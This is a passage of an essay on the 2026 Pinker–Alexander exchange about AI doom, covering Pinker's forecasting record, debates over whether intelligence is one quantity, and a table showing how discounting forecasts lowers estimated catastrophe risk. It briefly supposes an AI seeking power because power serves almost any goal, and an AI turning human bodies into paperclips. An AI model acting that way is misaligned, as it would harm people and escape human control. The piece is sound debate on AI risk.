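Skeptics have also put their views on record. Pinker doubted AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and on September 20, 2026, Alexander publicly challenged him to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He denied having insulted Alexander but maintained that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

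In his letter, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that this continue. He cited a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark. He also recalled a 2017 spoof that "proved" no machine could be larger than a human. Its premise was that "larger" has no clear meaning, since a snake is long but thin, but a cruise ship is still larger than a person.

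The cruise ship example is a good reply to the claim that no machine could be more intelligent than people overall, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. A machine that understood chemistry far better than anyone alive would still have to find out whether a new drug worked in patients. How far simulation could replace such trials depends on the science.

Alexander then reviews Pinker's earlier comments on AI. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, at the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 GPT-3 couldn't reliably count the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected larger models to fix such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the addition. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon,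 and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By September 2026 OpenAI was claiming a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

An opponent chose these examples, and one of them is weaker than he suggests. Someone who doubts that AI will improve exponentially may still expect it to improve, and whether progress has been exponential depends on the unit used to measure it, as Thorstad's chess ratings show. But other evidence also suggests that skeptics have underestimated AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalled that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news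 report on his letter.

Pinker's record on GPT-3 is a reason to put less trust in his sense of what AI can't do, just as skeptics judge Kurzweil by his record. But neither man's record has any bearing on arguments that don't depend on his forecasts, such as Pinker's argument that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. Bostrom would answer that a machine needs no such desire, because power is useful for almost any goal.

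Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker takes biological terrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously and wants independent oversight of AI. Robbins (2026) observes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. They disagree about the risk of extinction, which Alexander has put at between one in five and one in three.

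### How far a bad record should lower the risk

To illustrate the effect of a poor forecasting record, suppose someone gives dangerous AI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2045 and, if it does arrive, a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then.

| Chance of dangerous AI by 2045 | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
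| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| 0.077 | 0.013 | 0.1% |

A reader who distrusts timeline forecasts might halve the first number, which halves the risk to 3 percent. To lower the risk to one in a thousand this way, the reader would have to cut that number from 0.6 to 0.01, which means being 99 percent sure that nobody will build such AI by 2045. A history of wrong dates can't justify that much confidence, especially since recent panels have mostly underestimated the pace of progress.

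The skeptic's best answer is that the second number should be discounted too, because it comes from the same people. In 2023 Pinker complained that they start from a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". He calls their probabilities "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. Carlsmith's estimate did vary with his mood, so the description fits him rather well. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced a podcast with Pinker by asking where such precise-sounding estimates come from, and nobody has a good answer for many of them.

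Halving both numbers gives 1.5 percent. To reach 0.1 percent by discounting them equally, the reader has to divide each by nearly eight.

Even two halvings may be too many, though. Suppose the skeptic thinks there is an even chance that the forecasters are deluded about AI, in which case no dangerous AI will arrive by 2045, and that otherwise both of their numbers are right. The risk is then half of 6 percent, or 3 percent. The delusion counts only once because the arrival of such AI would show that the forecasters had not been deluded, which would make their warning about it credible again. On these assumptions, the skeptic would have to be more than 98 percent sure that the forecasters are deluded to get the risk down to 0.1 percent.

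A skeptic can reject those assumptions, since people can be right about what AI will do and wrong about the danger. It would then make sense to discount the second number separately, but the record of singularity forecasts is little help in deciding by how much. Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky gave dates that were too early, or look likely to be, and they also expected a wonderful outcome. Correcting both predictions for enthusiasm would make the dates later and the outcome worse. Palladium's short record of false alarms is a better guide to exaggerated fear.

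Dividing by eight also moves the estimate toward zero, as if zero were the default for a claim that nobody can support. If Hubinger's 10 percent is only a mood, a reader should discard it and look for a replacement instead of shrinking it.

Kaplan thinks people may already have built something like artificial general intelligence, so for him the chance of building it is close to one and the history of failed timelines is irrelevant. His case rests entirely on a low chance that such a system would cause human extinction. He compares that risk to an alien invasion, which is also possible but worries nobody. But companies are deliberately building AI, which has no parallel in the alien case. Narayanan and Kapoor give better support for a low chance of extinction because they propose specific safeguards that engineers can test.
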